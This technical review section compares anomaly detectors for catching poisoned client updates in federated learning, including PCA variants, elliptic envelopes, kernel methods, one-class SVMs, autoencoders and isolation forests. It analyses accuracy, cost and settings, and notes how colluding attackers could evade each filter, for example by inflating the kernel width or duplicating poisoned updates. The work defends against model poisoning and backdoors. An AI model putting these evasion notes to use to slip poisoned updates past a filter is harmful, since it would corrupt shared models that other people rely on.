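Whether the poison ends up in $S$ depends on how many clients send it and how many weights it changes. Suppose $m$ colluding clients add the same push of length $s$, spread evenly over $q$ of the $d$ weights. Ignoring the rest of the table, putting the push in $L$ adds $s\sqrt{m}$ to the objective being minimised, and putting it in $S$ adds $ms\sqrt{q/d}$. The amount added is smaller for $S$ only if $m < d/q$.

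If the push covers every weight, $d/q$ is 1, so the poison from even two colluding clients goes into $L$, the supposedly honest part. If it covers only the digit network's last layer, $d/q$ is 324, and the poison goes into $S$ unless at least 324 clients collude. Robust PCA is therefore better suited to detecting attacks on a small part of the model than a shared push across all of it.

### The elliptic envelope

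The elliptic envelope fits an ellipse, or its many-dimensional equivalent, around the normal points. An update's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This is the same as dividing each squared principal coordinate by the variance of its component and adding up the results. A small deviation therefore counts for a lot in a direction where honest updates hardly vary.

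The method estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from only the most compact subset of the points, so that outliers don't stretch the ellipse. In the hard eight-client example, the most compact subset of five updates is A to E. The distances are then 7.0 for G, 6.6 for Q and 6.2 for P, and no other update is above 1.5. The robust fit clearly separates these three updates from the main group, but it still ranks G, which is honest, as the most abnormal.

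The method requires inverting $\Sigma$, which is possible only when there are more updates than features, so a server with 50 updates could not apply it to a million raw weights.

The security company F-Secure tested the method under much better conditions in 2020 (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020, *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*). The shared model was a table of how often programs start other programs on customers' computers, rather than a neural network. The company used this table to spot suspicious launches. Each client sent its own counts, and the server added them up. An attacker could send false counts to make a malicious launch look common.

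Marchal and colleagues reduced each client's counts to 18 features. They sorted launches into categories by rarity, and for each of nine categories they recorded its share of all the client's launches and the share of its most frequent pair of programs. They trained three detectors on 5,174 models from clients they assumed were honest, and compared them on 500 honest models and 4,500 poisoned ones.

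With the contamination set to 0.01, the elliptic envelope caught every poisoned model and flagged 0.6% of the honest ones. An isolation forest with 100 trees did almost as well, flagging 0.8% of the honest models, but its detection rate fell to 82.5% at a contamination of 0.005, while the envelope still caught 99.96%. A one-class support vector machine performed slightly better than the envelope, but the researchers preferred the simpler model.

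In a larger test, they trained the envelope on 18,291 models from one week and poisoned 1,000 of the 3,149 models from a later day. The envelope caught all 1,000 for each of the five launches they tried to disguise. When the attacker inflated the count of a single launch, 85% to 87% of the flagged models were poisoned, which implies that 7% to 8% of the honest models were flagged too. At that rate, if only five models had been poisoned, the envelope would have flagged about 240 honest ones. Against an attack that added many rare launches, a stricter setting flagged no more than about three honest models.

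*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) also reports tests in which an attack was divided among 5 to 50 clients. The envelope still caught nearly all of them. Robust aggregation did much worse, because few honest clients report any given rare launch. Five attackers defeated the median for four of the five launches, and ten defeated it for all five.

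F-Secure then ran the envelope for three months on more than 40,000 models a day, without retraining it. The envelope flagged 0.05% to 0.2% of them during a period with no known attack. This is unusually good evidence that a detector can stay stable in practice, but the conditions were much easier than in a typical round of federated learning, because the server had thousands of clients, a week of presumably clean data, and a short list of features designed around the attacks in the tests.

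The company also investigated 20 clients that the envelope had flagged repeatedly. Four were worth excluding: one was malfunctioning, two were undergoing security tests, and one belonged to someone doing unusual work such as malware analysis. The other 16 were legitimate, including five servers running routine maintenance and four computers with rare but harmless software.

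## Kernel methods and autoencoders: honest updates fill a curved region

PCA describes honest updates with straight directions, so it can miss a curved pattern. Suppose clients' photo collections range gradually from all animals to all vehicles. Their updates may then trace a curved path, because training responds nonlinearly to data. An update inside the bend is unlike any honest update, but it can still lie close to the average update.

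In the extreme case, the honest updates form a ring. Suppose eight honest updates, reduced to two numbers each, are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with a poisoned update at the centre. No straight line separates the poisoned update from the honest ones. If the server fits ordinary PCA to the honest updates, the poisoned one scores zero on both of PCA's measures, because the centre is exactly the honest mean.

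Kernel methods try to follow such curves by comparing updates through a similarity function, and autoencoders by learning to compress and rebuild them.

### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA maps the updates into a space with many more dimensions, where a curved pattern can become flat, and runs ordinary PCA there. The server never has to calculate positions in that space. As Hoffmann's *Kernel PCA* (2005) explains, PCA can work entirely with inner products between points, and a kernel function supplies these directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

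$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The kernel is 1 for identical updates and close to 0 for updates much further apart than $\sigma$.

Hoffmann (2007), in *Kernel PCA for Novelty Detection*, used the residual in the new space as an anomaly score. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of updates. This gives an $n \times n$ matrix $K$.
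2. Centre the matrix, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean in the new space: $\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \bar K_i - \bar K_j + \bar K$, where $\bar K_i$ is the mean of row $i$ and $\bar K$ is the mean of all entries.
3. Find the $r$ eigenvectors of $\tilde K$ with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_l$, and scale each eigenvector $a_l$ so that its squared length is $1/\lambda_l$.
4. Compute the coordinates of each update $x$ along these components, $y_l(x) = \sum_i a_{l,i}\,\tilde K(x_i, x)$.
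5. Subtract the part that the components explain from the squared distance to the mean:

$$R(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i k(x_i, x) + \bar K - \sum_{l=1}^{r} y_l(x)^2 .$$

Ordinary PCA can also score an update by how far it lies along the leading components. Tan, Ottewill and Thornhill (2020), in *Monitoring Statistics and Tuning of Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, show that the equivalent score is unreliable with a Gaussian kernel. As an update moves away from the others, its kernel values all fall towards zero, so its coordinates stop growing and can shrink again. An extreme update can therefore get a low score, just as a typical one does. The residual doesn't have this problem at reasonable kernel widths, but it does level off, so a client that multiplies its update by 1,000 scores about the same as one that multiplies it by 100.

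### Too narrow, too wide

The kernel width largely determines what the method can detect. In the ring example, suppose the server fits the eight honest updates, keeps two components, and then scores three new updates. The residuals are:

| Update | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight honest updates (average) | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.00010 |
| New honest update, on the circle between two others | 1.13 | 0.26 | 0.00010 |
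| New honest update, at radius 1.2 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.00024 |
| Poisoned update, at the centre | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.00020 |

At a kernel width of 1, the poisoned update clearly scores highest. At 0.1, the kernel is practically zero between any two of the original eight updates, so the method has learned only their exact positions, and any new update looks abnormal, honest or not.

At $\sigma = 10$, all the kernel values are close to 1, and the method is almost the same as ordinary PCA. Tan and colleagues derive this from the approximation $e^{-z} \approx 1 - z$ for small $z$. When $\sigma$ is much larger than every distance, the centred kernel matrix is approximately $2/\sigma^2$ times the matrix of ordinary centred inner products, so the two matrices have nearly the same eigenvectors. The small remaining differences are no longer enough to identify the poison, and the honest update at radius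 1.2 scores higher than the poison does.

Tan and colleagues recommend the smallest width that gives an acceptable false alarm rate on held-out normal data, and no more than $\sqrt2$ times the largest distance between training points. They tested this on points scattered around a parabola, using 250 points for training and 250 for choosing the width. With the chosen width, $\sigma^2 = 1.5$, the method detected all 394 anomalies and raised false alarms on about 1% of new normal points. Much wider kernels also gave few false alarms but missed more anomalies, so a low false alarm rate alone does not show that the width is right.

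A federated server is in a worse position, because it has no data it knows to be normal. The upper limit is also too loose in the ring example. It allows a width of 2.83, at which the honest update at radius 1.2 already scores slightly higher than the poisoned one (0.029 against 0.026).

### The median rule and very long vectors

A common rule of thumb sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of updates. In the ring example this gives $\sigma = 1.41$, and the poisoned update still scores highest, at 0.25 compared with 0.21 for the honest update at radius 1.2.

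The rule makes the kernel most responsive to small differences in distance. If a typical distance is $D$ and one pair is slightly closer, its kernel value changes by an amount proportional to $u e^{-u}$, where $u = D^2/\sigma^2$. This is largest when $u = 1$, which means $\sigma = D$. A width three times too large reduces the response to about a quarter of the maximum, while a width three times too small reduces it to 0.3%, so it is safer to choose a width that is too large.

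This matters most for raw updates, whose distances are nearly equal when random noise dominates. The useful widths then all lie near a single value, $D$, and a poorly chosen width makes every pair look equally different or equally similar. Even with the best width, the kernel values differ little because the distances do. When $\sigma = D$, every pair has a kernel value near $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and with the 0.11% spread calculated earlier, typical values differ only in the fourth decimal place.

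A default kernel width can be far from the right one. *Source code for pyod.models.kpca* (Tamamori) implements Hoffmann's score for PyOD, a Python library of outlier detectors. Its default corresponds to a $\sigma$ equal to the square root of the number of features, which is 1,290 for the digit-recognition network. If a typical weight changes by 0.01 in a round, two updates are only about 18 apart, so every kernel value is 0.9998 and the server is effectively running ordinary PCA. Rescaling each weight to a variance of 1 would avoid this.

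The same code keeps every component by default, so if the server fits the detector to a round and scores that same round, all the residuals are zero apart from rounding errors. With the default contamination of 10%, the detector would still flag a tenth of the clients, based only on those errors.

The median rule adjusts to each round, which helps because updates usually shrink as training converges. But if 15 of 50 clients collude, 630 of the 1,225 pairs include at least one attacker, which is more than half. The attackers could then make the median, and therefore the width, as large as they like by sending enormous updates in different directions. A check on the length of each update would catch these updates.

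### The eight clients and a learned attack

The ring example assumes that the server fits the method to honest updates only. In the hard eight-client example, the server also has to fit it to the two poisoned updates, P and Q. With one component and the kernel width set to the median distance, 3.69, the honest update G has the largest residual, 0.87, followed by another honest update, E, at 0.17. Q and P have residuals of only 0.12 and 0.11, because the first component points largely towards them.

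A narrow kernel makes this worse. At a width of 0.5, the colluding updates P and Q are the only pair whose kernel value is far above zero, so they determine the first component. Their residuals are 0.07, while those of the six honest updates are between 0.82 and 0.84, so the method rates the honest updates as more anomalous than the colluding ones.

With no components, the residual depends only on an update's average kernel value, an estimate of local density similar to the one in LoMar. At the median width, G then scores 1.04, Q 0.67 and P 0.63, while no other update scores above 0.35. The poisoned pair stands out from the main group again, although G still ranks first. Adding components helps the method fit both a curve of honest updates and the poisoned updates.

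### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the points. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, describe the goal as finding a simple region that a new point from the same source will fall outside with no more than a chosen probability. In the kernel's high-dimensional space, the method looks for a flat boundary with the points on one side and the origin on the other. It solves

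$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\varphi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0 ,$$

where $\varphi(x_i)$ is the position of update $i$ in that space and $\xi_i$ measures how far the update lies on the wrong side. The solution is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i, x) - \rho ,$$

and the server rejects an update if $f(x)$ is negative. The updates with $\alpha_i > 0$, called support vectors, are the ones that define the boundary. Back in the original space, the boundary can be curved or even split into several closed regions, one for each group of honest clients.

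The parameter $\nu$ limits how many training points can lie outside the boundary. The weights $\alpha_i$ must add up to 1, none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$, and every point outside the boundary has that maximum weight. At most $\nu n$ points can therefore lie outside, and at least $\nu n$ must be support vectors. With 50 clients and $\nu = 0.1$, the boundary leaves out at most five. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* sets $\nu$ to 0.5 by default, which would allow the server to reject up to half the clients in a round.

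In practice, $\nu$ works much like a contamination setting. Roth (2004), in *Outlier Detection with One-class Kernel Fisher Discriminants*, objects that most one-class methods can't strictly detect outliers, because the user has to specify the expected fraction of outliers in advance.

The kernel width matters just as much. If it is far too small, every training update becomes a support vector on the boundary, and the machine rejects every new update. If it is far too large, the boundary approaches a sphere, which in the ring example would include the poisoned update at the centre. A width of 1 worked well for kernel PCA but is too large here. The poisoned update's average kernel value is 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the honest updates, so the machine accepts it. The machine rejects the poisoned update only when the width is below about 0.86.

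Ordinary tuning methods don't solve this. *Autonomously Determining the Parameters for SVDD with RBF Kernel* concerns support vector data description, a closely related method that encloses the points in a sphere in the kernel's space. The paper points out that training on a single class can reveal normal points that the detector rejects, but not anomalies that it accepts. Cross-validation therefore measures only one of the detector's two error rates.

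One-class machines can still work well on short lists of features with plenty of clean data, as in F-Secure's tests.

### Kernels in federated learning

In *Detection and Mitigation of Label-Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Systems*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2021) built on the method of Tolpegin and colleagues, which produces a plot but no decision rule. They reduced the dimensionality of the updates with kernel PCA instead of ordinary PCA, then applied k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre.

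Li and colleagues report better results than with the original method, but this is only modest evidence that honest updates lie on a curve. Ordinary PCA is the special case of kernel PCA in which the kernel is very wide, so a kernel tuned on known attacks should at least match it. Clustering makes the method more practical, but k-means set to two clusters will split the updates even if every client is honest, so the server needs another test before it removes either cluster.

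*KeTS* (2025) first gives each client a trust score based on its current and past updates, and only then uses kernel density estimation to divide the scores into groups. Because each client has a single score, the kernel is applied to single numbers instead of distances between very long vectors. Detection then depends mainly on whether the trust score reflects the attack.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder $f$, compresses an update $x$ into a short code, and its second half, the decoder $g$, tries to rebuild the update from that code. Training minimises the total error,

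$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - g(f(x_i))\rVert^2 ,$$

and each update's own error serves as its anomaly score. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the best possible autoencoder with $r$ code values keeps the same subspace as PCA with $r$ components. Non-linear layers allow the network to fit a curved surface instead.

Unlike a kernel method, an autoencoder can learn which combinations of weights matter. But it needs many examples, and one round provides few. If the input has 3,000 numbers and the first layer has 64 units, that layer alone has about 192,000 weights. A network this flexible can memorise 20 or 50 updates, including the poisoned ones.

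In the 2019 autoencoder study, Li and colleagues trained the autoencoder on model weights collected from earlier rounds. To keep the computation manageable, they used 3,000 randomly chosen weights from the last convolutional layer, about a third of its total.

Their test used FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten characters from 3,500 people, with each writer as one client. The data is naturally heterogeneous because people's handwriting differs. Six of the 20 writers in each round were attackers. When the server dropped clients with above-average scores, the shared model was almost as accurate as without an attack. Under sign flipping, where attackers reverse the signs of their weights, the autoencoder defences beat the best robust aggregation rule by at least 10%.

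They also tried keeping every client but giving suspicious ones less weight. A client's anomaly score is $A = (1 + e)/(1 + e_{\min})$, where $e$ is its reconstruction error and $e_{\min}$ is the smallest error in the round. The server multiplies the client's usual weight by $A^{-2}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A client with a score of 3 gets a ninth of the weight of an equally large client with a score of 1. Unusual honest clients lose less influence than they would if they were removed, but so do subtle attackers. If an attacker's 3,000 weights are each off by 0.01, the error is 0.3, and the attacker keeps about 59% of its normal influence when the smallest error is close to zero.

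The three attacks in the study were sign flipping, random noise and training in the wrong direction, all of which change the weights a lot. Li and colleagues left targeted poisoning for later work. The training data also have to be mostly clean.

### Learning normality from a poisoned round

*Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025) explains why poisoned training data do so much damage. An autoencoder trained on both honest and poisoned updates learns to reconstruct both, so the gap between their reconstruction errors shrinks. Colluding clients benefit most because training minimises the total error. Learning a pattern that 30 clients share lowers that total a lot, while ignoring one honest client with rare data raises it only slightly.

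Huang proposes DVTG, a two-network method meant to reduce this problem without clean data. It uses variational autoencoders, in which the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code. Training penalises distributions that differ from a standard bell curve, which discourages the network from giving every update its own unrelated code.

DVTG trains the first network on all the updates from early rounds and keeps the half of them with the smallest errors. It then trains a second network only on that half, restricting each code value to between −2.5 and 2.5 so that extreme updates have less influence. In later rounds, the server scores updates with the second network and drops any whose error is more than two standard deviations above the mean error of the selected half.

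Huang tested the method on MNIST with 100 clients, most of which had only two of the ten digits. The detection rates were:

| Attack | Share of attackers | One network | DVTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 10% | 80.4% | 89.9% |
| Sign flipping | 20% | 77.1% | 90.3% |
| Sign flipping | 30% | 78.2% | 90.6% |
| Random noise | 10% | 82.6% | 95.3% |
| Random noise | 20% | 84.2% | 95.1% |
| Random noise | 30% | 80.0% | 96.6% |

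With 30% of clients flipping signs, the shared model's accuracy fell to about 50% without a defence but reached nearly 90% with DVTG.

The second network clearly helped, but the false alarm rate is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. With 30% sign flipping, the precision and detection rate imply that DVTG flagged 3.4% of honest clients, while the reported accuracy implies 8.5%. Some of the F1 scores, mostly for the single network, also don't match the precision and detection rates beside them.

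The threshold could cause many more false alarms when nobody attacks. Suppose honest errors follow a bell curve and the two networks give similar errors. The half of the updates with the lowest errors then has a lower mean and a smaller spread than the whole round, so a threshold two standard deviations above that half's mean is only 0.41 of the whole round's standard deviations above the whole round's mean. About 34% of honest clients would exceed it. Real errors may have a different distribution, but Huang reports detection results only for rounds in which at least 10% of clients attack.

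The test also leaves out the hardest cases. Each digit is about equally common across clients, so no honest client is as isolated as G. Neither attack tries to imitate honest updates. If many colluding clients sent similar, carefully designed updates, the first network could rebuild them well and pass them on to the second as clean examples.

*GeminiGuard*, another unsupervised defence from 2025, combines deviations in the weights with the model's internal representations. Huang describes it as lightweight and robust to several attacks when data is heterogeneous, but expects it to become less stable when clients differ severely.

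### Learning normality from outside data

The server can avoid poisoned training data by supplying its own. *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) does this with 100 public images. Before federated learning begins, the server trains a copy of the model on these images and saves it after each pass through the data. It then runs the images through every saved copy and records the outputs of the second-to-last layer. A variational autoencoder learns to rebuild these outputs, given the correct label of each image.

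In each round, the server runs the same images through every client's model, subtracts a robust average of all the clients' outputs from each client's output, and measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the difference. It drops every client whose error is above the round's mean.

Bellafqira and colleagues compared this with FedCVAE, an earlier defence that applies a similar autoencoder to a sample of each model's weights. FedCVAE needs no training in advance. It also subtracts a robust average, and updates close to that average produce small errors. This suggests that the score mainly measures distance from the average. If so, the autoencoder adds little to computing that distance directly, which is much simpler.

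In the experiment, 50 of 1,000 clients took part in each round, and 10% or 30% of all clients were malicious. FedCAM and FedCVAE handled noise and sign-flipping attacks about equally well. FedCAM did much better when attackers added a white square to images of the digit 8 and labelled them as 3. It stopped this backdoor from the start of training, while FedCVAE often let attackers through, especially when there were more of them.

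A backdoor may alter how the model processes images while barely changing the weights, which could explain the difference. But the test's public images came from the same data set as the clients' images and did not contain the white square. Every client also had similar data. Bellafqira and colleagues leave heterogeneous data for future work. With such data, 100 images might not represent what honest clients have learned.

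## Choosing a detector: accuracy, cost and stability

Few studies have tested several of these detectors against the same federated attack, and those few used easy tests. Benchmarks of general anomaly detection are much larger, but their data are not much like model updates. Together, these sources provide some guidance on accuracy. For detectors that compare whole updates, computing requirements hardly affect the choice, but the settings and threshold affect it a great deal.

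### Comparisons on federated attacks

Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) provide the most direct comparison of detectors in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*. They trained models on MNIST with 50 or 100 clients, a quarter of them malicious. The attackers shifted every label by one, sent amplified fake updates, or trained on mislabelled synthetic digits. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) correctly classified 97.0% of cases as honest or malicious, compared with 88.8% for an isolation forest, 87.8% for local outlier factor (LOF) and 81.9% for the elliptic envelope.

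However, the detectors all scored each client's loss and its precision, recall and F1 score for every digit, not its weights. Mapakshi and colleagues also chose each detector's settings using labels that marked clients as honest or malicious, which a server without labels can't do. If a quarter of the cases are malicious, a rule that never flags anyone is 75% accurate, so the envelope's 81.9% is only 6.9 percentage points better.

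The tuning may explain why the one-class SVM won. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) describes an earlier comparison of six detectors in which the one-class SVM came last unless the researchers tuned it on a much larger labelled set than they used for the others.

The one-class SVM filter used by Mapakshi and colleagues helped most against the fake updates, which had reduced the accuracy of three types of network to chance. It made almost no difference against the synthetic digits, but that attack did little damage even without the filter.

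In *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Anusuya and Karthika Renuka (2026) treated each client's weights as a signal, kept the five strongest frequency coefficients, and passed them to k-means clustering, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest. With 11 clients and two attackers, all three methods found the attackers. With three attackers, k-means missed some, but the other two still found them all.

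This is one extra attacker in one small experiment, so it is weak evidence against k-means. The attacks were also crude. The attacked clients' models were 60% to 64% accurate on MNIST, compared with more than 97% for the honest ones, so a server could have found them without a detector by testing each model on a hundred labelled digits. The paper reports a precision of 93% and a recall (detection rate) of 91% for the method as a whole, but does not give these figures for each detector.

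An older comparison from 2024 tested six defences on four data sets. Three of them first reduced the dimensionality of the updates: one used PCA, one used kernel PCA, and one used robust PCA followed by PCA. All three then used k-means to split the updates into two clusters and dropped the smaller one. The other defences were Krum, the median, and a reputation system called CONTRA. The attackers planted a targeted error, amplified it, and trained their updates to stay close to honest ones.

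With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, all three clustering defences held attack success to 0% on Fashion-MNIST. With 40% malicious, attack success was close to 100% for all six defences. Neither result helps in choosing between PCA and kernel PCA, because the first test was too easy, and the second too hard, to show a difference between them. Kernel PCA gave the most accurate shared model in the first test, but accuracy can depend on how many honest clients a defence drops.

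### What general benchmarks add

General benchmarks test detectors on tables of medical records, satellite measurements, network traffic and similar data. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal point. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, ran 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 data sets and found none that was statistically better than all the others. Bouman and colleagues compared 32 detectors on 52 data sets, averaging each one over a range of settings because a user without labels could not pick the best. *RIFT* includes a rerun on the smaller ADBench data sets with default settings. The mean AUCs were:

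| Detector | *RIFT* rerun | Bouman and colleagues, all data | Bouman and colleagues, "global" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | not tested | 0.773 | 0.824 |
| Isolation forest | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| Robust covariance (as in the elliptic envelope) | not tested | 0.756 | 0.779 |
| One-class SVM | 0.734 | 0.723 | 0.781 |
| Autoencoder | not tested | 0.720 | 0.782 |
| PCA | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.763 |
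| LOF | 0.648 | 0.630 | 0.603 |
| Connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) | not tested | 0.592 | 0.553 |

The two studies rank their four shared detectors in the same order, but they use many of the same data sets, so they are not independent evidence. The isolation forest looks like a sensible default, and LOF looks poor.

The averages hide large differences between data sets, though. In the *RIFT* rerun, LOF scored 0.896 on a data set of letters and the isolation forest scored 0.636. On breast cancer data, LOF scored 0.385, which is worse than guessing, and the isolation forest scored 0.987. The anomalies in the breast cancer data are malignant tumours, which are numerous enough that many have other anomalies as neighbours.

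Bouman and colleagues found that their data sets fell into two groups. In about three-quarters of them, which they call global, the anomalies lie in regions that are sparse compared with the whole data set, and isolation forests did best. In the rest, which they call local, the anomalies lie in regions that are sparse only compared with their surroundings. The best detector on the local data sets was kNN, a simpler method that scores each point by its mean distance to its nearest neighbours. LOF and COF were also among the best there, and PCA came second to last. This result is partly circular, because Bouman and colleagues grouped the data sets by which detectors did well on them. But two data sets that earlier researchers had built to contain global and local anomalies fell into the expected groups.

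Han and colleagues compared detectors on generated anomalies of known types. Local outlier factor (LOF) was the best unsupervised detector for local anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones, which are the closest match to colluding clients. The one-class SVM was the best unsupervised method for clustered anomalies. However, they generated these by multiplying the mean of the normal data by five, which usually puts the cluster far from the normal data, and colluding clients can stay much closer.

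They also copied the anomalies in each data set up to six times. With six copies, the median unsupervised detector's AUC fell by 16%, while the AUC of detectors trained on labels barely changed. An attacker who controls several clients can create the same kind of duplicates by sending one poisoned update from all of them. Irrelevant features did less harm, lowering the AUC of unsupervised detectors by up to about 10% when random noise made up half of the features.

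With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised detector. A server that has confirmed a few past attacks could therefore gain a lot from using them as labelled examples. On generated local anomalies, however, LOF, which uses no labels, beat nearly every method that did, probably because a few examples could not represent the many ways a point can be slightly unusual. An attacker who changes tactics would cause a similar problem.

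These benchmarks apply best to data with few features. The *RIFT* rerun left PCA, LOF and the one-class SVM out of any data set with more than 500 features, and a model has at least thousands of weights. The anomalies also arose naturally or came from a formula, so nobody had designed them to evade a detector. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still lists older detectors, namely isolation forest, kNN, LOF and one-class SVM, as competitive baselines for tabular data.

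### The cost of reading the updates

The detectors differ in how their running time grows with the number of updates, $n$, and the number of weights, $d$. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

| Detector | Comparing the updates | Work after that |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | $n^2 d$ | $n^2 \log n$ |
| PCA | $n^2 d$ | $n^3$ |
| Kernel PCA | $n^2 d$ | $n^3$ |
| One-class SVM | $n^2 d$ | usually between $n^2$ and $n^3$ |
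| Isolation forest with $t$ trees | none | $t\,n \log n$ |
| Elliptic envelope on $p$ features | none | $np^2 + p^3$ per fit |
| Autoencoder with $m$ weights | none | $n\,m$ per pass through the updates |

Suppose 100 clients each send an update with 10 million weights. At four bytes per weight, the updates take up 4 GB. The table of inner products between updates has 100 × 100 entries, and each entry takes 10 million multiplications. The total is $10^{11}$ multiplications, or about half that if the server calculates each pair only once. An ordinary server processor can do this in seconds.

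After that, the detector works on only 100 points. PCA and kernel PCA take about $n^3$ operations, or one million, which is 1/100,000 of the work of comparing the updates. Sorting the distances for LOF takes even less. The cubic term would equal the work of comparing the updates only if there were as many clients as weights.

Cost is therefore no reason to prefer PCA, kernel PCA or LOF over the others. All three can start from the same table, because the squared distance between two updates is

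$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = x\cdot x + y\cdot y - 2\,x\cdot y .$$

Once a server has calculated the inner products for one of these detectors, it can run the other two with almost no extra computation. It can also try 20 values of $k$ or 20 kernel widths without reading the updates again. The run times in the 2024 comparison fit this calculation. Runs with kernel PCA took about 4% longer than runs with PCA, and the slowest of the six defences took only 14% longer than the fastest, although these times include training, which the defence does not affect.

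Robust PCA takes more computation, because each iteration of the usual algorithms takes about as much as computing the full set of inner products, and they run for dozens of iterations or more. An autoencoder that takes all 10 million weights as input needs even more. With 64 units in its first layer and a matching output layer, it would have 1.28 billion weights, 128 times as many as the model it protects. A hundred training passes over 100 updates would take about $4 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications. If the server samples 3,000 weights from each update, as Li and colleagues did in 2019, the same training takes about $10^{10}$.

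An isolation forest, by contrast, takes very little computation on raw updates because it ignores nearly all of their values. Each update passes about eight cuts per tree, so 100 trees look up roughly 84,000 values out of a billion. If the server first reduces each update to a list of statistics, it has to read every weight, but only once or a few times.

Random projection can take more computation than it saves. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula, keeping all distances among 100 updates within 10% requires projecting each update to about 5,900 numbers. Projecting all 100 takes $6 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, about 60 times as many as computing the exact inner products. Sparse or structured projections need less computation, but an ordinary one saves time only when there are more clients than numbers in each projected update.

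Comparing models by their outputs can take as much computation as comparing their weights. Zhang and colleagues, whose LOF defence compares outputs, argue that inspecting weights can add heavy computation for complex models. But in a fully connected network with 10 million weights, each test image takes about 10 million multiplications, so passing 100 images through 100 client models takes about $10^{11}$, as many as the inner products. A convolutional network with as many weights takes more because it uses each weight many times per image.

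Memory is the more serious problem. Plain federated averaging can add each update to a running total and then delete it, so it only has to store the total, which takes about 40 MB. A filter has to keep all 100 updates, in memory or in storage, until it has decided which ones to average. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 100 full updates would take 3.2 TB. Adapters with 3.41 million weights, like those in the *Safe-FedLLM* experiments, would take 1.4 GB.

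Running time matters when there are many clients and few features. F-Secure scored more than 40,000 models a day. For $n = 40{,}000$ models, a kernel matrix has 1.6 billion entries, and $n^3$ is $6.4 \times 10^{13}$. Bouman and colleagues point out that an isolation forest's running time grows in proportion to the number of points, while that of neighbour methods grows with its square, or with $n \log n$ at best.

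*RIFT* reports timings for both large and small data sets. On 19,020 points with ten features, PCA took 0.003 seconds, the isolation forest 0.19, LOF 0.27 and the one-class SVM 7.6. On a hepatitis data set with about 80 patients, close to the number of updates in a federated round, the isolation forest took 0.09 seconds and the others about 0.001 seconds each. Differences this small would not matter in practice on a server.

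### Random seeds

An isolation forest gives slightly different scores each time, because it picks its cuts at random. The forest's AUC varied by about 2% of its mean across the ten seeds in the *RIFT* rerun, while the AUCs of LOF, PCA and the one-class SVM did not vary. Autoencoders also depend on the seed, because training starts from random weights.

A variation of 2% can matter because the server makes decisions about individual clients. With 50 updates, an update's path length typically varies by about two cuts from tree to tree. Averaging 100 trees reduces the error to 0.2 cuts, which moves a score of 0.50 by about 0.01. If two clients on either side of the threshold have scores that close, the random seed can determine which one the server drops. With 1,000 trees, the error in the score falls to about 0.003, and for a few dozen updates the extra trees require almost no additional computation.

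Adding trees does not fix the larger problem with raw weights, which is that each forest splits on a different small sample of them. In the earlier attack on the digit network's last layer, a forest might detect the attacker with one random seed but miss it with the next three.

A detector with no randomness can still be inaccurate. In the *RIFT* rerun on the smaller data sets, LOF's results did not vary with the seed, but it had the lowest mean AUC of all the detectors tested. Repeatable scores also help an attacker, who can run the same detector on guesses of the honest updates and adjust the poisoned update until it passes.

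### Sensitivity to settings

For most detectors, the settings affect the result far more than the random seed does, and the clearest example is the choice of $k$ for LOF. In a synthetic test in *RIFT* where the anomalies formed one tight cluster, LOF had an AUC of 0.365 and the isolation forest had 0.956. With $k = 10$, LOF worked until the cluster exceeded ten points and then failed, as expected from the limits on $k$ derived earlier.

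The isolation forest's sample size is a similar setting. *RIFT* reports the effect of sample size for its own method, which also builds trees from random samples, but not for isolation forests. On mammography data, where many anomalies are nearly identical, the method's AUC fell from 0.914 with four points per tree to 0.859 with 256. On satellite data, the same increase raised the AUC from 0.611 to 0.677. The number of trees hardly affected the mean AUC on either data set. No single sample size was best for both, and a server's operator can't tell in advance which data set its clients' updates will resemble.

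A fixed kernel width becomes too large as training converges. If the server sets the width to the typical distance between updates in the first round, and that distance later falls to a tenth of its initial value, the kernel's response to a small relative difference in distance is less than 3% of its maximum. The median rule avoids this by recalculating the width each round.

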